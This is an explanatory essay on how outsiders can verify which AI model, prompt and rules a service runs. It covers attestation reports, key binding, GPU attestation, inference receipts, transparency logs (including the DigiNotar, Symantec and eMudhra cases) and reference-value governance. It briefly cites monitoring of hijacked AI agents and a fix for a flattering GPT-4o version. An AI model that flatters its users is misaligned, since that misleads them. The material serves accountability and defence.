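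A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) addresses both by isolating a program from the machine's owner. AI services mostly use a type called a confidential virtual machine. Cloud companies divide one physical computer into several virtual machines using a program called the hypervisor, which can normally read everything inside them. A processor with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX technology encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory and blocks the hypervisor from changing it. AMD classes the hypervisor, the device drivers, the cloud company's management software and the other virtual machines on the computer as untrusted.

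When the hypervisor creates a confidential virtual machine, the processor hashes its starting contents before any of its code runs. This hash is the launch measurement. Software inside the virtual machine can then request an *attestation report* from the processor, which is a signed record of the measurement and the security settings. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes a design in which the measurement covers the core of the operating system, the files it needs to start and its startup options. Intel's version has one register for the launch measurement and four more that software can extend later, by the same rule as a TPM's.

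The signature is useful only if the outsider can tell that the key belongs to a genuine chip. AMD's security processor derives the key from a secret unique to the chip and from the version of its security patches, according to *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. The chip therefore signs with a different key after its firmware is patched. An AMD certificate authority signs a certificate for each key, and AMD's root key signs the authority's own certificate. The outsider's software needs only AMD's public certificates to check this chain. The pharmacy operator could invent a report and sign it with a key of its own, but AMD would not have certified that key. An operator who extracted a genuine key from a chip could forge reports, so the check also depends on the hardware keeping its key secret.

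The checker also has to read the settings in the report, because a virtual machine can run in a debug mode that lets the hypervisor look inside it. A report from such a machine can have the right measurement and a valid signature even though the machine is not protected from the hypervisor.

### Old reports and borrowed machines

The pharmacy operator could run the approved program on Monday, save the report, then install the program with the limit of 60 and keep showing everyone Monday's report. To prevent this, the outsider sends a *nonce*, a long random number chosen for that check. The software in the TEE puts the nonce in a part of the report that it may fill in freely, and the processor signs the nonce together with the measurement. Monday's report can't contain a nonce chosen later, so the outsider can tell that the report is old.

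The nonce shows only that the processor signed the report after the outsider chose that number. The launch measurement in the report may be weeks old, and the machine's state could change a second after the signing.

The operator could also own two machines, an honest one and a dishonest one. When a patient's app sends a nonce to the dishonest machine, that machine forwards it to the honest one and passes back the honest machine's report. The report is fresh and genuine, but it describes a different computer from the one that will answer the patient.

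*Key binding* closes this gap. When the approved program starts, it generates a pair of encryption keys inside the TEE and never lets the private key out. It then fills the free part of the report with

$$D = H(\text{nonce} \,\|\, \text{public key})$$

The patient's app recomputes $D$, checks it against the signed report and encrypts the question with that public key. The dishonest machine can still pass the report along, but it can't read the question. Edgeless Systems builds its reports this way, using the key from TLS, the standard encryption for web connections. The method works only if the measured program never reveals the private key, so whoever reviews the source code has to check that too.

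### Who checks the report

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for these exchanges. The IETF published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334, an informational document rather than a formal standard. It defines three main roles. The *attester* is the machine that produces the evidence. The *verifier* compares the evidence with *reference values*, the measurements that approved software should produce, and reaches a verdict. (Guaranteed safe AI uses the same word for its proof checker.) The *relying party* uses the verdict to decide whether to deal with the machine. In the pharmacy case, the chain's server is the attester, the patient's app is the relying party, and the regulator might run the verifier. Whoever supplies the reference values decides which software counts as approved.

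Evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the *passport model*, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier and receives a signed verdict, which it shows to relying parties as a traveller shows a passport. In the *background-check model*, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier, as an employer might contact a job applicant's old university.

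The AI company Cohere uses both models in Model Vault Encrypted, a service that runs its language models in confidential virtual machines. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a proxy, a program that runs on the customer's computers and checks the server before sending it any data.

If the server has AMD processors, Cohere uses the background-check model. The proxy sends a new nonce each time it fetches the server's encryption key, receives the raw evidence and checks the processor's report against AMD's certificates itself. The proxy is therefore both verifier and relying party, which Birkholz and colleagues explicitly allow. If the server has Intel processors, Cohere uses the passport model. An Intel service called Intel Trust Authority sends the server a nonce, examines the evidence and issues a signed token that expires after a few minutes. The proxy checks Intel's signature on the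 token. In both cases, the proxy also confirms that the measurements match Cohere's approved policy and that the encryption key belongs to the attested machine.

Customers on the AMD route get a fresh response to their own challenge and need no outside service to verify the processor's report. On the Intel route, they rely on Intel's service as well as its chips, though they can ask Intel for evidence that the service ran unmodified code. Someone could replay an Intel token during the few minutes it is valid, but would gain little, because the token is bound to a key that only the attested machine holds. On either route, the customer depends on a proxy and reference values that Cohere supplies. Cohere says the server software is open source and reproducible, so a customer could rebuild it and compare the measurements.

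Cohere's web app also shows a green shield beside each protected model. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns customers not to rely on the shield, because nothing connects it to the machine that handles their requests.

### Adding the GPU

Large models do most of their computing on GPUs, which the processor's report doesn't cover. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have their own confidential mode. The GPU produces a report on its firmware and driver and signs it with its own key. An NVIDIA service compares these measurements with reference values that NVIDIA has signed. Cohere's proxy also requires that the GPU started with debugging off and confidential mode on.

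The processor's report and the GPU's report have to come from the same system. Otherwise the pharmacy operator could present a genuine report from a protected GPU while its virtual machine sent patients' questions to a different, unprotected one. Secret Network's *AMD SEV-SNP attestation report key fields* describes one solution, in which the part of the processor's report that the virtual machine can fill in holds a fingerprint of the virtual machine's TLS certificate, followed by the nonce from the GPU's report. An outsider who finds the same nonce in both reports knows that the software in the virtual machine accepted that particular GPU report.

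The matching nonce doesn't show that the virtual machine then used that GPU. The outsider relies on the measured software to open an encrypted connection to the GPU it has checked and refuse any other. The Trusted Computing Group describes newer accelerators that support such a connection, with the encryption ending inside the virtual machine, so the operator's own system has access only to encrypted traffic.

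Even then, the GPU's report identifies its firmware and driver, but not the model it is running. The virtual machine loads the weights onto the GPU later, so the evidence about the weights has to come from the virtual machine.

### What the measurement leaves out

A launch measurement describes the software as it was before it started running. It doesn't cover a settings file that the guardrail later reads from a network drive, and it doesn't change if an attacker uses a bug to overwrite the dose limit in memory.

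The approved program may also let the operator change the rules. If the guardrail has an administrator's page for adjusting the limit, the operator can raise it to 60 without changing the code. Cohere limits such opportunities by including in its measurements a policy that lists which programs may run inside the virtual machine. This stops an engineer from starting a new program there, but not from using a feature of an approved one.

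The measured code can also be wrong. A guardrail that fails to add up the day's doses still has a valid hash. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only if someone has linked it to an audit or to code that the public can inspect.

### Measuring weights and prompts that load later

Once an outsider knows which program is running, that program can measure whatever it loads next, just as the firmware measures the operating system. Designers can do this in several ways, which differ in how the outsider learns of a change.

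One way to cover the files on a machine's disk is to put their expected hash inside something the hardware already measures. Cohere's AMD servers, which run on Microsoft's Azure cloud, use this method. The launch measurement covers the firmware that runs a virtual TPM, a software version of the TPM security chip. The processor's report is tied to the virtual TPM's key, which signs its registers. One register covers the operating system's startup options, which include the top hash of a read-only file system. Linux checks each block of data against that hash as it reads it. Changing one character in any of those files would change the top hash, and therefore the startup options and the register. The operator must issue new reference values to update a file, which is slow, but a regulator might welcome that.

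The program can also extend one of Intel's runtime registers with the hash of each file before using it. A changed prompt then alters that register but not the program's own measurement. This is more convenient for an operator who edits prompts often, but the change goes undetected unless the verifier also checks that register.

A program can also sign the hashes with its attested key and attach them to each answer. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes this for research funders that use a language model to help score applications. Applicants shouldn't see the scoring rules, because they would tailor their applications to the model, but an applicant who appeals needs evidence that the funder used the declared rules. The TEE measures the weights, the scoring rules and the prompt template, and the funder publishes a signed list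 of the approved hashes when it adopts the policy. For each application, the program signs a bundle containing the measurement, the attestation report, a timestamp, the model's output and hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text and the full model input. An auditor could then detect swapped rules without publishing them. This would also suit the pharmacy chain if it wanted to keep its prompt private. Bicakci adds that flawed rules would pass every check if applied consistently.

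### Can hardware attest what a program does?

Vivek Haldar, Deepak Chandra and Michael Franz raised this problem in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004). They objected that a hash identifies a program without showing how it behaves. The hash also changes with the smallest patch, so a verifier would need a list of acceptable hashes for every version of every program on every kind of machine. The three proposed measuring only one layer of software, a virtual machine like the one that runs Java programs. That layer would examine the programs it ran, enforce limits on them, and report their properties to the outsider. They built a prototype and tried it on a peer-to-peer network and a distributed computing program.

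A hash reveals exactly which software someone is using. In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble warned that a company could use that information to refuse service to anyone running a competitor's operating system. They proposed that the machine show only that it has a required property. A trusted party could certify in advance which configurations have that property.

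For the pharmacy assistant, the property might be that the guardrail enforces the dose rule, and a testing laboratory could certify each version that does. The operator could then fix bugs without updating the reference value in every patient's app, but patients would be trusting the laboratory's judgement. Guaranteed safe AI suggests a version closer to Haldar, Chandra and Franz. The hardware would measure the proof checker, the specification and the world model. The proof checker would admit only guardrails with a valid proof, so it would reject one with a limit of 60, whatever its hash.

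Both approaches still begin with a hash, because someone has to know that the proof checker or the virtual machine is the right one before believing its results. Such properties are also much easier to establish for a guardrail that compares numbers than for a language model, whose behaviour nobody can yet derive from its weights.

Some researchers now check the behaviour of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, built a system for supercomputing centres that records what each agent does, such as the files it opens and the addresses it contacts. The system signs these records and compares them with limits declared for the agent's task. It detected all four types of attack they tried. The declared limits alone caught 75%, and catching the rest required a list of known attack patterns. However,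 they assume that the defender controls the computers, the monitoring software and the verifier. The system can protect an operator from an agent that an attacker has hijacked, but a patient who distrusts the operator would first need evidence, again in the form of a hash, that nobody had altered the monitoring software.

### Receipts for single answers

An attestation report describes a machine, while a patient who has received bad advice wants evidence about one answer. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a standard format for this. It is an individual draft submitted to the IETF in July 2026, and it will lapse on 6 January 2027 unless its author renews it. The program in the TEE signs a small file for every request it answers. These are the main contents:

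| Content | What an outsider needs in order to check it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the model files | The approved hash |
| Hash of the request | The request as sent |
| Hash of the response | The response as received |
| Hash of the attestation report | The report itself |
| Measurement registers | The report, its certificates and the reference values |
| Nonce (optional) | To have chosen the nonce |
| Time of the answer | No check possible |
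| Version of the policy in force | No check possible |

The last two rows are only the program's own statements. The policy version is text that the operator chooses, such as "policy-2026.02", and the operator could leave it unchanged after raising the dose limit. The format has no separate entry for the system prompt or the sampling settings, though Tsyrulnikov lists both as candidates for a later edition.

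A receipt shows that an answer came from a TEE only if the signing key is bound to the attestation report and the verifier checks both the report and the receipt. Since programs usually obtain the report once, at startup, even a valid receipt shows only that a key belonging to the attested program signed its contents. It doesn't prove that the model produced that response to that request. The outsider must again have reviewed the code to know that the program signs a response only with the request that produced it.

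The format covers the processor but not the GPU. On Intel hardware, two of the registers that can identify the application are optional, and Tsyrulnikov warns that a verifier must insist on the ones it needs, because a program could otherwise omit them. The accompanying software carries out the full procedure only on Amazon's Nitro system. On Intel machines, it still uses one report to bind the key and a separate one whose hash goes into the receipt, and under the draft, that arrangement doesn't count as proof that an answer came from a TEE. Other proposals are competing with this one. The IETF's *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a draft from August, mentions formats for the actions of AI agents and for decisions about access between machines.

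### The altered dose limit

Suppose the pharmacy chain runs its assistant in an Intel confidential virtual machine, and a patient's app checks the attestation report before sending each question. The regulator has supplied the reference values for the version with a 40-milligram limit.

If the limit is a number in the guardrail's code, and that code is part of the measured system, changing the number to 60 changes a register's value. The app then finds a mismatch and doesn't send the question.

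If the guardrail reads the limit from a settings file after launch, and nothing hashes that file, the operator can change the limit and every check will still succeed. The guardrail's code matches the hash in the manifest, the registers hold the approved values, and the processor signs a fresh report containing the patient's nonce and the right encryption key. After such a change, a patient who asks about 50 milligrams gets an immediate answer that no pharmacist has seen.

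The guardrail could close this gap by extending a runtime register with the hash of the settings file before using the file. Any app that compares the register with the expected value would then detect a change to the settings.

If the guardrail does this every time it rereads the file, the register also preserves the history. Say the operator switches to 60 in the evening, when few pharmacists are on duty, and back to 40 before morning. With $a$ for the hash of the approved file and $b$ for the hash of the altered one, the register now holds

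$$H(H(H(0 \,\|\, a) \,\|\, b) \,\|\, a) \quad\text{instead of}\quad H(0 \,\|\, a)$$

and restoring the old file doesn't restore the old value. The operator can clear the register by restarting the virtual machine with the approved file. An app that checked during the night would have refused to send its question, but an inspector who asks for a report the next morning will find nothing wrong.

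## How do transparency logs expose a secret change?

The pharmacy operator could erase the evidence of a night with the wrong dose limit by restarting the server, because the only record was in the server's own register. A *transparency log* keeps the record elsewhere, in a public list. New entries can be added, but nobody can remove or alter an old one unnoticed. The largest such logs record website certificates. Google engineers designed them after a break-in at a Dutch company in 2011.

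### The forged certificates of 2011

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site sends a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to that web address. The signer is a *certificate authority*, an organisation whose own key the makers of browsers and operating systems trust. There are scores of these authorities, and in 2011 browsers would accept a certificate for almost any website from any of them, so Gmail's security depended on the least careful one.

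DigiNotar was one of these authorities. In the summer of 2011 an intruder in its network issued at least 531 forged certificates, including one, dated 10 July, that covered every Google address. They bore DigiNotar's real signature, so browsers accepted them. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the forgeries it could find, but it missed the Google certificate and did not disclose the breach. Someone then used that certificate to intercept Gmail traffic in Iran, where the security firm Fox-IT later counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses.

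The forgery was discovered at the end of August, seven weeks after the intruder made it, when an Iranian user asked on a Google forum about a warning in Chrome. Chrome showed the warning because Google had written the correct keys for its own sites into the browser, a protection that almost no other website had. Google couldn't have found the certificate by searching, because nobody kept a public list of the certificates that authorities issued.

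Much the same thing happened in India in 2014, when a government body's certificates for Google addresses turned out to be unauthorised. According to the PKI Consortium (2014), an industry group, Microsoft identified 45 domain names at risk, but the full extent of the misuse was unclear. Entrust (2014), a certificate authority, reported the argument that prevention would sometimes fail and that website owners needed a way to find out when someone had issued a certificate in their name.

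### The hash tree

Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google published a design for this, called Certificate Transparency, as RFC 6962 in 2013. A second version, RFC 9162, changed the message formats in 2021 but kept the same hash tree. Browsers stayed with the first version.

A log could publish a single hash of its whole list, but then anyone who wanted to check one entry would have to download all the others. Certificate Transparency uses a *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, in which hashes are combined in pairs until only one is left, the *root*. There is one rule for hashing an entry $d$ and another for combining two hashes $a$ and $b$:

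$$\text{leaf}(d) = H(\texttt{00} \,\|\, d) \qquad\qquad \text{node}(a,b) = H(\texttt{01} \,\|\, a \,\|\, b)$$

Without the extra byte at the front, 00 or 01, a forger could join the two hashes that go into a node and present the result as a log entry. Its hash would equal the node's, so the forger could appear to prove that the log contained an entry nobody had submitted.

Here is the tree for a log with eight entries, numbered 0 to 7. The two digits in a label give the first and last entries it covers, so h03 covers entries 0 to 3.

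```
                      h07
            h03                 h47
       h01       h23       h45       h67
     h0   h1   h2   h3   h4   h5   h6   h7
```

Suppose entry 5 is the certificate for the pharmacy chain's website. The company that runs the log has signed the root, h07, and someone who has the certificate wants to check that it is in the log. The log sends three hashes, h4, h67 and h03, which make up an *inclusion proof*. The checker works upwards:

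1. Hash the certificate to get h5.
2. Combine h4 and h5 to get h45.
3. Combine h45 and h67 to get h47.
4. Combine h03 and h47, and compare the result with the signed root.

If entry 5 were a different certificate, h5 would be different, and so would everything computed from it. To make a missing certificate pass the check, the log's operator would need to find hashes that combine to the signed root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

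Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of a billion entries needs 30 hashes, because $2^{30}$ is slightly more than a billion. At 32 bytes each, they take up 960 bytes.

An inclusion proof covers only one entry, so the log also provides a *consistency proof*, which shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose a checker saved the root when the log had six entries. When the number of entries isn't a power of two, the tree splits at the largest power of two below it, which here is four, so the old root was node(h03, h45). After two more entries arrive, the log signs the new root, h07, and sends the checker h03, h45 and h67 as the proof.

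The checker combines h03 with h45 and compares the result with the root it saved. It then combines h45 with h67 to get h47, combines h03 with h47, and compares the result with the new root. Both calculations use the same h03 and h45, so entries 0 to 5 must be the same in both trees. If the company running the log had replaced entry 2 in the meantime, the new tree would have a different h03, and nothing the log could send would pass both comparisons.

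### Promises, monitors and browsers

Certificate authorities issue certificates in seconds and don't want to wait for a log to rebuild its tree. RFC 6962 therefore lets the log answer at once with a *signed certificate timestamp*, a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, normally 24 hours. The authority usually places these promises inside the certificate. If the log fails to add the certificate in time, the signed promise is evidence against the log. Many newer logs add the entry first and answer afterwards.

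Chrome, Safari and Firefox make logging compulsory by rejecting any certificate that doesn't carry promises from enough logs. Chrome requires two or three, depending on how long the certificate is valid, from logs run by at least two organisations. The rule applies to honest authorities too. *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) lists 16 authorities that, within about a week, mishandled a routine switch to new logs and issued certificates that some or all of the main browsers rejected.

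A browser usually checks only the signatures on the promises, because asking the log for an inclusion proof would reveal to the log's operator which website the user is visiting.

The log accepts any certificate that a recognised authority has signed, whether or not the website's owner wanted it. An intruder like the one who broke into DigiNotar could submit a forged Google certificate, collect the promises and start intercepting traffic minutes later. Unlike in 2011, though, the certificate would now be on a public list. A *monitor*, a program that downloads every new entry and searches it for certain names, would find it, and Google could then have it revoked and blocked. The forgery would work until then, because the log makes bad certificates detectable but doesn't prevent them.

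### When a log shows different people different lists

The proofs so far assume that everyone sees the same root. If the intruder also controlled the logs, they could create a *split view* by showing Gmail users in Iran a tree that included the forged certificate and showing Google's monitor a tree that left it out. Each tree would pass every inclusion and consistency check that its own audience made.

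If a log operator shows different trees to different people, the deception is hard to maintain because the two trees can never be merged again. No consistency proof can link a root from one side of the split to a later root from the other, so anyone who obtains a signed root from each side can prove the fraud.

One defence is *gossip*, in which users, websites and monitors share and compare the roots and promises they have seen. An IETF group drafted a protocol for this but never finished it. One difficulty is privacy, since a user who shares the promise for a site's certificate reveals that they visited the site. Chrome does a more limited check, comparing a sample of the certificates its users encounter with Google's own copy of the logs.

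The other defence is to have *witnesses*. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it saw from each log. When the log produces a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and adds its own signature only if the proof is correct. The witness never looks at the entries, so the work is cheap. Users then accept a root only if at least $k$ out of $n$ witnesses have signed it. To get signatures on two conflicting roots, the log would need at least

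$$2k - n$$

witnesses to sign both. With ten witnesses and a requirement of seven signatures, that is four dishonest witnesses.

In 2026, witnesses are common in small software logs and rare elsewhere. Users of Sigsum, a log for software signatures started in Sweden, can set their software to reject anything that too few witnesses have signed. Google has given small dedicated devices to volunteers in several countries, who run them as witnesses. But browsers don't require witness signatures on certificate logs. They rely on the rule requiring promises from different organisations, so a fraud would need at least two log operators to collude.

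That may change with Merkle Tree Certificates, which combine the certificate and the log. Feisty Duck, a security publisher, noted the first experimental draft in 2023. The design mainly aimed to keep certificates small once they need the much longer signatures that can withstand quantum computers. Later versions also let browsers require signatures from independent parties. Google and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, have been testing the design.

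Logs have also failed, though so far the causes appear to be accidents and break-ins rather than fraud. In May 2020 Feisty Duck's newsletter reported that the private key of a DigiCert log had been compromised. A thief with that key could sign promises for certificates that never reach the log, but would still need a promise from a second organisation to meet Chrome's requirements. In 2021 a single flipped bit, perhaps caused by a cosmic ray, left another DigiCert log with an entry that no longer matched the log's signed root. DigiCert couldn't repair it because the design forbids changing old entries, so the log had to close. In 2023 a log called Sabre issued invalid promises.

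### What the logs caught

The best-known success came in September 2015, when Google's monitoring found log entries for google.com certificates that Thawte, an authority owned by Symantec, had issued on 14 September without Google's knowledge. Google announced the discovery four days later. Symantec said employees had made the certificates as an internal test. It dismissed those employees and at first reported 23 test certificates. After Google found more in a few minutes of searching the logs, Symantec revised its count to 164 certificates covering 76 real domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains.

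Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. In January 2017 the security researcher Andrew Ayer searched the logs and found another batch of unauthorised Symantec certificates. The investigation that followed raised doubts about at least 30,000 more, issued over several years through partner companies that Symantec had supervised badly. Chrome withdrew trust in Symantec's certificates in stages and finished in October 2018, by which time Symantec had sold its certificate business.

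DigiNotar's false account of a contained intrusion lasted for weeks, while Google could check Symantec's figure of 23 on the day it appeared. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Symantec wasn't hiding and logged the 2015 certificates itself.

Logged certificates can also go unnoticed for a long time. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina CA issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) states that the company learned of them only in September 2025, through its programme for reporting security flaws and a Certificate Transparency mailing list. Cloudflare sells certificate alerts to others, but its own alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses.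 It found no sign of abuse, and the main browsers other than Microsoft's had never trusted Fina. But the evidence had been public for more than 18 months, far longer than DigiNotar's forgery went undiscovered.

### The eMudhra keys

The case of eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, is more awkward because the logs contained no evidence of the problem. Authorities keep their most important keys, the root keys, offline and use them to sign *intermediate* certificates, whose keys then sign website certificates. On 30 April 2025 eMudhra generated a batch of 24 intermediates, eight of which had private keys that anyone could guess.

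The private keys should have been random 384-bit numbers. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight from the public certificates in under a second on a laptop. The public key is a fixed point on a curve added to itself $d$ times, where $d$ is the private key. None of the private keys was above 255, so Helme only had to try $d = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. One key was 4 and another was 56. Markovic (2026) reports in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* that eMudhra blamed a faulty script, which had created a second set of keys with labels much like those of the proper ones.

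An attacker with any of the six intermediates meant for websites could have forged a certificate for any site. The other two were for signing software. Another authority, Sectigo, had also signed all eight, so devices that trusted Sectigo's root but not eMudhra's accepted them too.

A researcher known as Wayne found the weak keys on 17 October 2026 while checking the Common CA Database, where certificate authorities must list their intermediate certificates. He signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each key and sent the signatures to the browser makers. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and Firefox was blocking the certificates by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome blocked the website keys the same evening. Its block list identifies public keys by their hashes, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android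 Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), so the block automatically covered Sectigo's copies. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October.

The response took only hours, but the discovery took seventeen and a half months, even though the certificates were public the whole time. Helme points out that they looked normal, since 4 gives a valid public key, and that the flaw could only be found by trying small numbers. Any of the thousands of people who work with these records could have done that, but apparently either no one did or anyone who did chose not to tell the browser makers.

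The logs did help settle what had happened since. They contained no website certificate signed with the weak keys. By default, Chrome rejects certificates without promises from logs, so a forged certificate without them would not have worked there. MK's *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup* reports that eMudhra cited the same records to support its statement that the intermediates had never issued a certificate to a customer.

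That evidence covers only software that checks for log promises, however. Helme lists programs that by default check neither the logs nor whether a certificate has been revoked, including curl, Python, Node, Git and most other tools that fetch data over the internet without a browser. An attacker who wanted to send such a program a false update had no reason to log the forged certificate, and would have left no trace. Certificates for signing software don't go into these logs either. On 30 October, Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) was still tracking signs of attempted exploitation and the part of the internet that remained exposed.

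eMudhra announced that it would leave the global website certificate business, as Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, reported on 22 October. It had said that none of its other intermediates were affected, but iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* later reported the revocation of eight more and Microsoft's withdrawal of trust. Mozilla's *eMudhra* incident record was still open on 10 November.

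Google used the logs to phase out eMudhra's other root. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* sets a cut-off based on the earliest log promise in each certificate. An authority can't backdate that promise, because the log signs it, but it can write any date it likes on the certificate itself. In 2016 Mozilla found that the Chinese authority WoSign had backdated some certificates to get around a deadline.

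eMudhra had earlier been late adding entries to the database itself. Chrome's rules require an authority to list a new intermediate within seven days. In an incident report on Mozilla's public tracker, eMudhra admitted that it had created several on 11 July 2024 and listed them only on 23 September. Chrome's staff noticed in November 2025, more than a year after eMudhra had corrected the omission. When a public record relies on people to file their own entries, somebody needs to check for missing ones.

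### Logs for software

Developers soon applied the same tree to programs. Since 2019 the Go programming language has used a *checksum database*, a log run by Google that holds the hash of each version of each public Go package. When a developer downloads a version for the first time, the Go tool asks for an inclusion proof of its hash and a consistency proof from the last root the tool received. Every developer's computer checks these proofs itself, which is stricter than what browsers do. An attacker can't give one company a special version of a package without publishing a second hash or splitting the log.

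A transparency log ensures that every user receives the same version of a package, but it does nothing about a package that was malicious from the start. In 2021 someone published a Go package containing a hidden backdoor, under a name very similar to that of BoltDB, a popular database. Once Google's servers had stored and logged that version, the attacker replaced the public source code on GitHub with a clean copy. People who read the code on GitHub found nothing wrong, while the Go tool kept delivering the logged version to every user, with a correct proof each time. The security company Socket exposed the backdoor in February 2025, after more than three years.

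Rekor, the log of the Sigstore project, records software signatures. Each entry contains the software's hash, the signature and information that identifies the signer. If a thief signs a release in a developer's name, the developer can find the signature by monitoring Rekor.

Google also logs the system software of its Pixel phones. A phone's owner can compute the hash of the installed system and ask for proof that it is in the log. This confirms that the phone has a version Google released publicly, not one made specially for that phone. Of these checks, this comes closest to what an outsider would want to know about an AI server, though the phone's owner has the device in hand.

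### A log for AI systems

A log for an AI system would need to include at least the manifest of each release and the measurement that servers running that release should report. It could also include each amendment to the specification, with the approvals the agreed procedure requires. Apple already publishes a log of the software for its AI servers, and its devices will not send data to a server running software that isn't in the log.

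In the pharmacy case, the regulator approved the manifest whose top hash is 3ab6e05f, with a limit of 40 milligrams. Before sending a question, the patient's app would ask for a fresh attestation report and proof that the log contains the report's measurement. The operator would have to log the version with a limit of 60 milligrams, whose top hash is d47c19a8, before running it. The operator could still switch to that version for one night and restart the servers in the morning, but the log entry would remain.

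Two requirements carry over from the web. The log and the measurement have to cover the settings file, or the operator can change the limit with no new entry. The software that patients use also has to perform the check. If the phone app requires a log entry and the chain's website doesn't, website users lack that protection, as curl and Python users did in the eMudhra case.

Once an entry appears, the harder problem is telling whether it is legitimate. Google knows which certificates it has ordered, so its monitor can flag an unexpected one for google.com as false without any judgement. Even this check can be less simple in practice. In 2016 Facebook's monitoring raised an alarm over certificates for parts of its own site, which a supplier had ordered with the approval of another Facebook team. But someone at Facebook could find that out within hours.

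For an AI system, the operator is in Google's position and is also the party under suspicion. It knows whether d47c19a8 is a legitimate release, but it won't report itself if it raised the limit on purpose. Everyone else sees a new hash, and the line-by-line manifest shows that the change is in the guardrail settings. They can't tell from that file's salted hash whether the operator raised a dose limit or corrected a spelling mistake.

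Someone else therefore has to judge whether a logged change was authorised. With the pharmacy assistant, the regulator can do this easily because it has a list of what it approved, and anything else is unauthorised. The analogy with certificates works well here. Most AI services have no such regulator. Their operators might publish prompts and settings in full so that anyone could compare versions, or show the files behind the hashes to an auditor who reports on each change. Weights are the hardest to check, because an auditor would have to test the model even with the complete file.

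A large AI company may alter prompts, routing and safeguards many times a week, and an auditor who receives hundreds of legitimate changes a month will probably miss some bad ones. Even Cloudflare missed twelve certificates for one of its best-known addresses.

A log is still useful even if nobody can fully judge its contents. The operator can't quietly give one journalist or political party a different version, because that version would need its own entry, and an entry that only a few users ever encounter would be suspicious. The operator also can't later deny that a version existed, so a regulator who learns in March of a harmful answer given in January can demand the files that match January's hashes.

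An AI log could also support a waiting period, which certificate logs can't. Patients' apps could refuse any version that had been in the log for less than, say, two days, giving the regulator time to object before the change affected any patients. Browsers couldn't impose this delay because websites need certificates within minutes, but most changes to a medication assistant are less urgent. The drawback is that urgent fixes would be delayed too. OpenAI's quick prompt fix for the flattering version of GPT-4o, made late on a Sunday night, would not have reached users until Tuesday.

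## How can an outsider tell that the attested rules are the current ones?

An attestation report identifies the program a machine has loaded, and a transparency log makes it hard to hide that the program exists, but neither establishes that anyone agreed to that program. The pharmacy operator could log its 60-milligram version, launch it in a genuine TEE and answer every challenge with a fresh, valid report, because the processor measures and signs whatever the operator loads.

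The operator may be able to evade the current rules without a new program. Suppose that new evidence about the painkiller leads the regulator to lower the limit from 40 milligrams a day to 20. The program with the old limit still has the regulator's signature and its entry in the log. If the operator restarted it, that would be a *rollback*, which means running an older, approved version after it has been replaced. A patient who asked about 40 milligrams would again get an immediate answer, and an app that checked only for a valid report, a signature and a log entry would find all three.

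The processor reports a hash, which the patient's app compares with a reference value. The processor has no information about agreements or dates. As Bicakci notes, the strength of the evidence depends partly on how up to date the list of approved hashes is. So the outsider needs to know who keeps that list and how soon changes to it reach the app.

### Who chooses the reference values

The simplest arrangement is for the operator to publish the list, as Cohere does for its customers. This protects customers against the cloud company that owns the machines, and against an employee who can access the servers but can't edit the list. It doesn't protect them against the operator, which can add the hash of the 60-milligram program on the day it installs that program.

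The operator can somewhat limit its own ability to change the approved values by building them into the program that users install. Sol PBC makes a journal app whose users can run a small AI model on their own computers or pay the company to run it in Microsoft's cloud. jer and extro (2026) explain in *confidential processing* that the approved values are part of the app's open-source code, so the company can't change what an installed app accepts without releasing a new version to everyone. The release is public, though most people install updates without reading what changed.

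The drawback is that old values stay in use. In November 2026 Sol PBC introduced a new server image that fixed two security flaws, but kept the old one in service while users updated their apps. Even an up-to-date app could connect to a server running either image. The company plans a public log, held outside its control, that the app would check before sending anything, but has set no date.

A public log exposes secret versions, but the operator normally writes the entries. By adding an entry, the operator acknowledges that the version exists, but this doesn't show that anyone else accepted it.

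The remaining option is to require signatures from the parties to the agreement. The app would accept a version only if, say, three of four named organisations had signed its manifest. Of these arrangements, only this one takes the decision away from the operator, but it is also the most work, because each organisation has to guard a key and review every release. If the operator changed something daily, the signers would soon approve releases without reviewing them. In a guaranteed safe AI design, the parties could sign only the specification, the world model and the proof checker, and let the operator replace the guardrail whenever the new one came with a valid proof.

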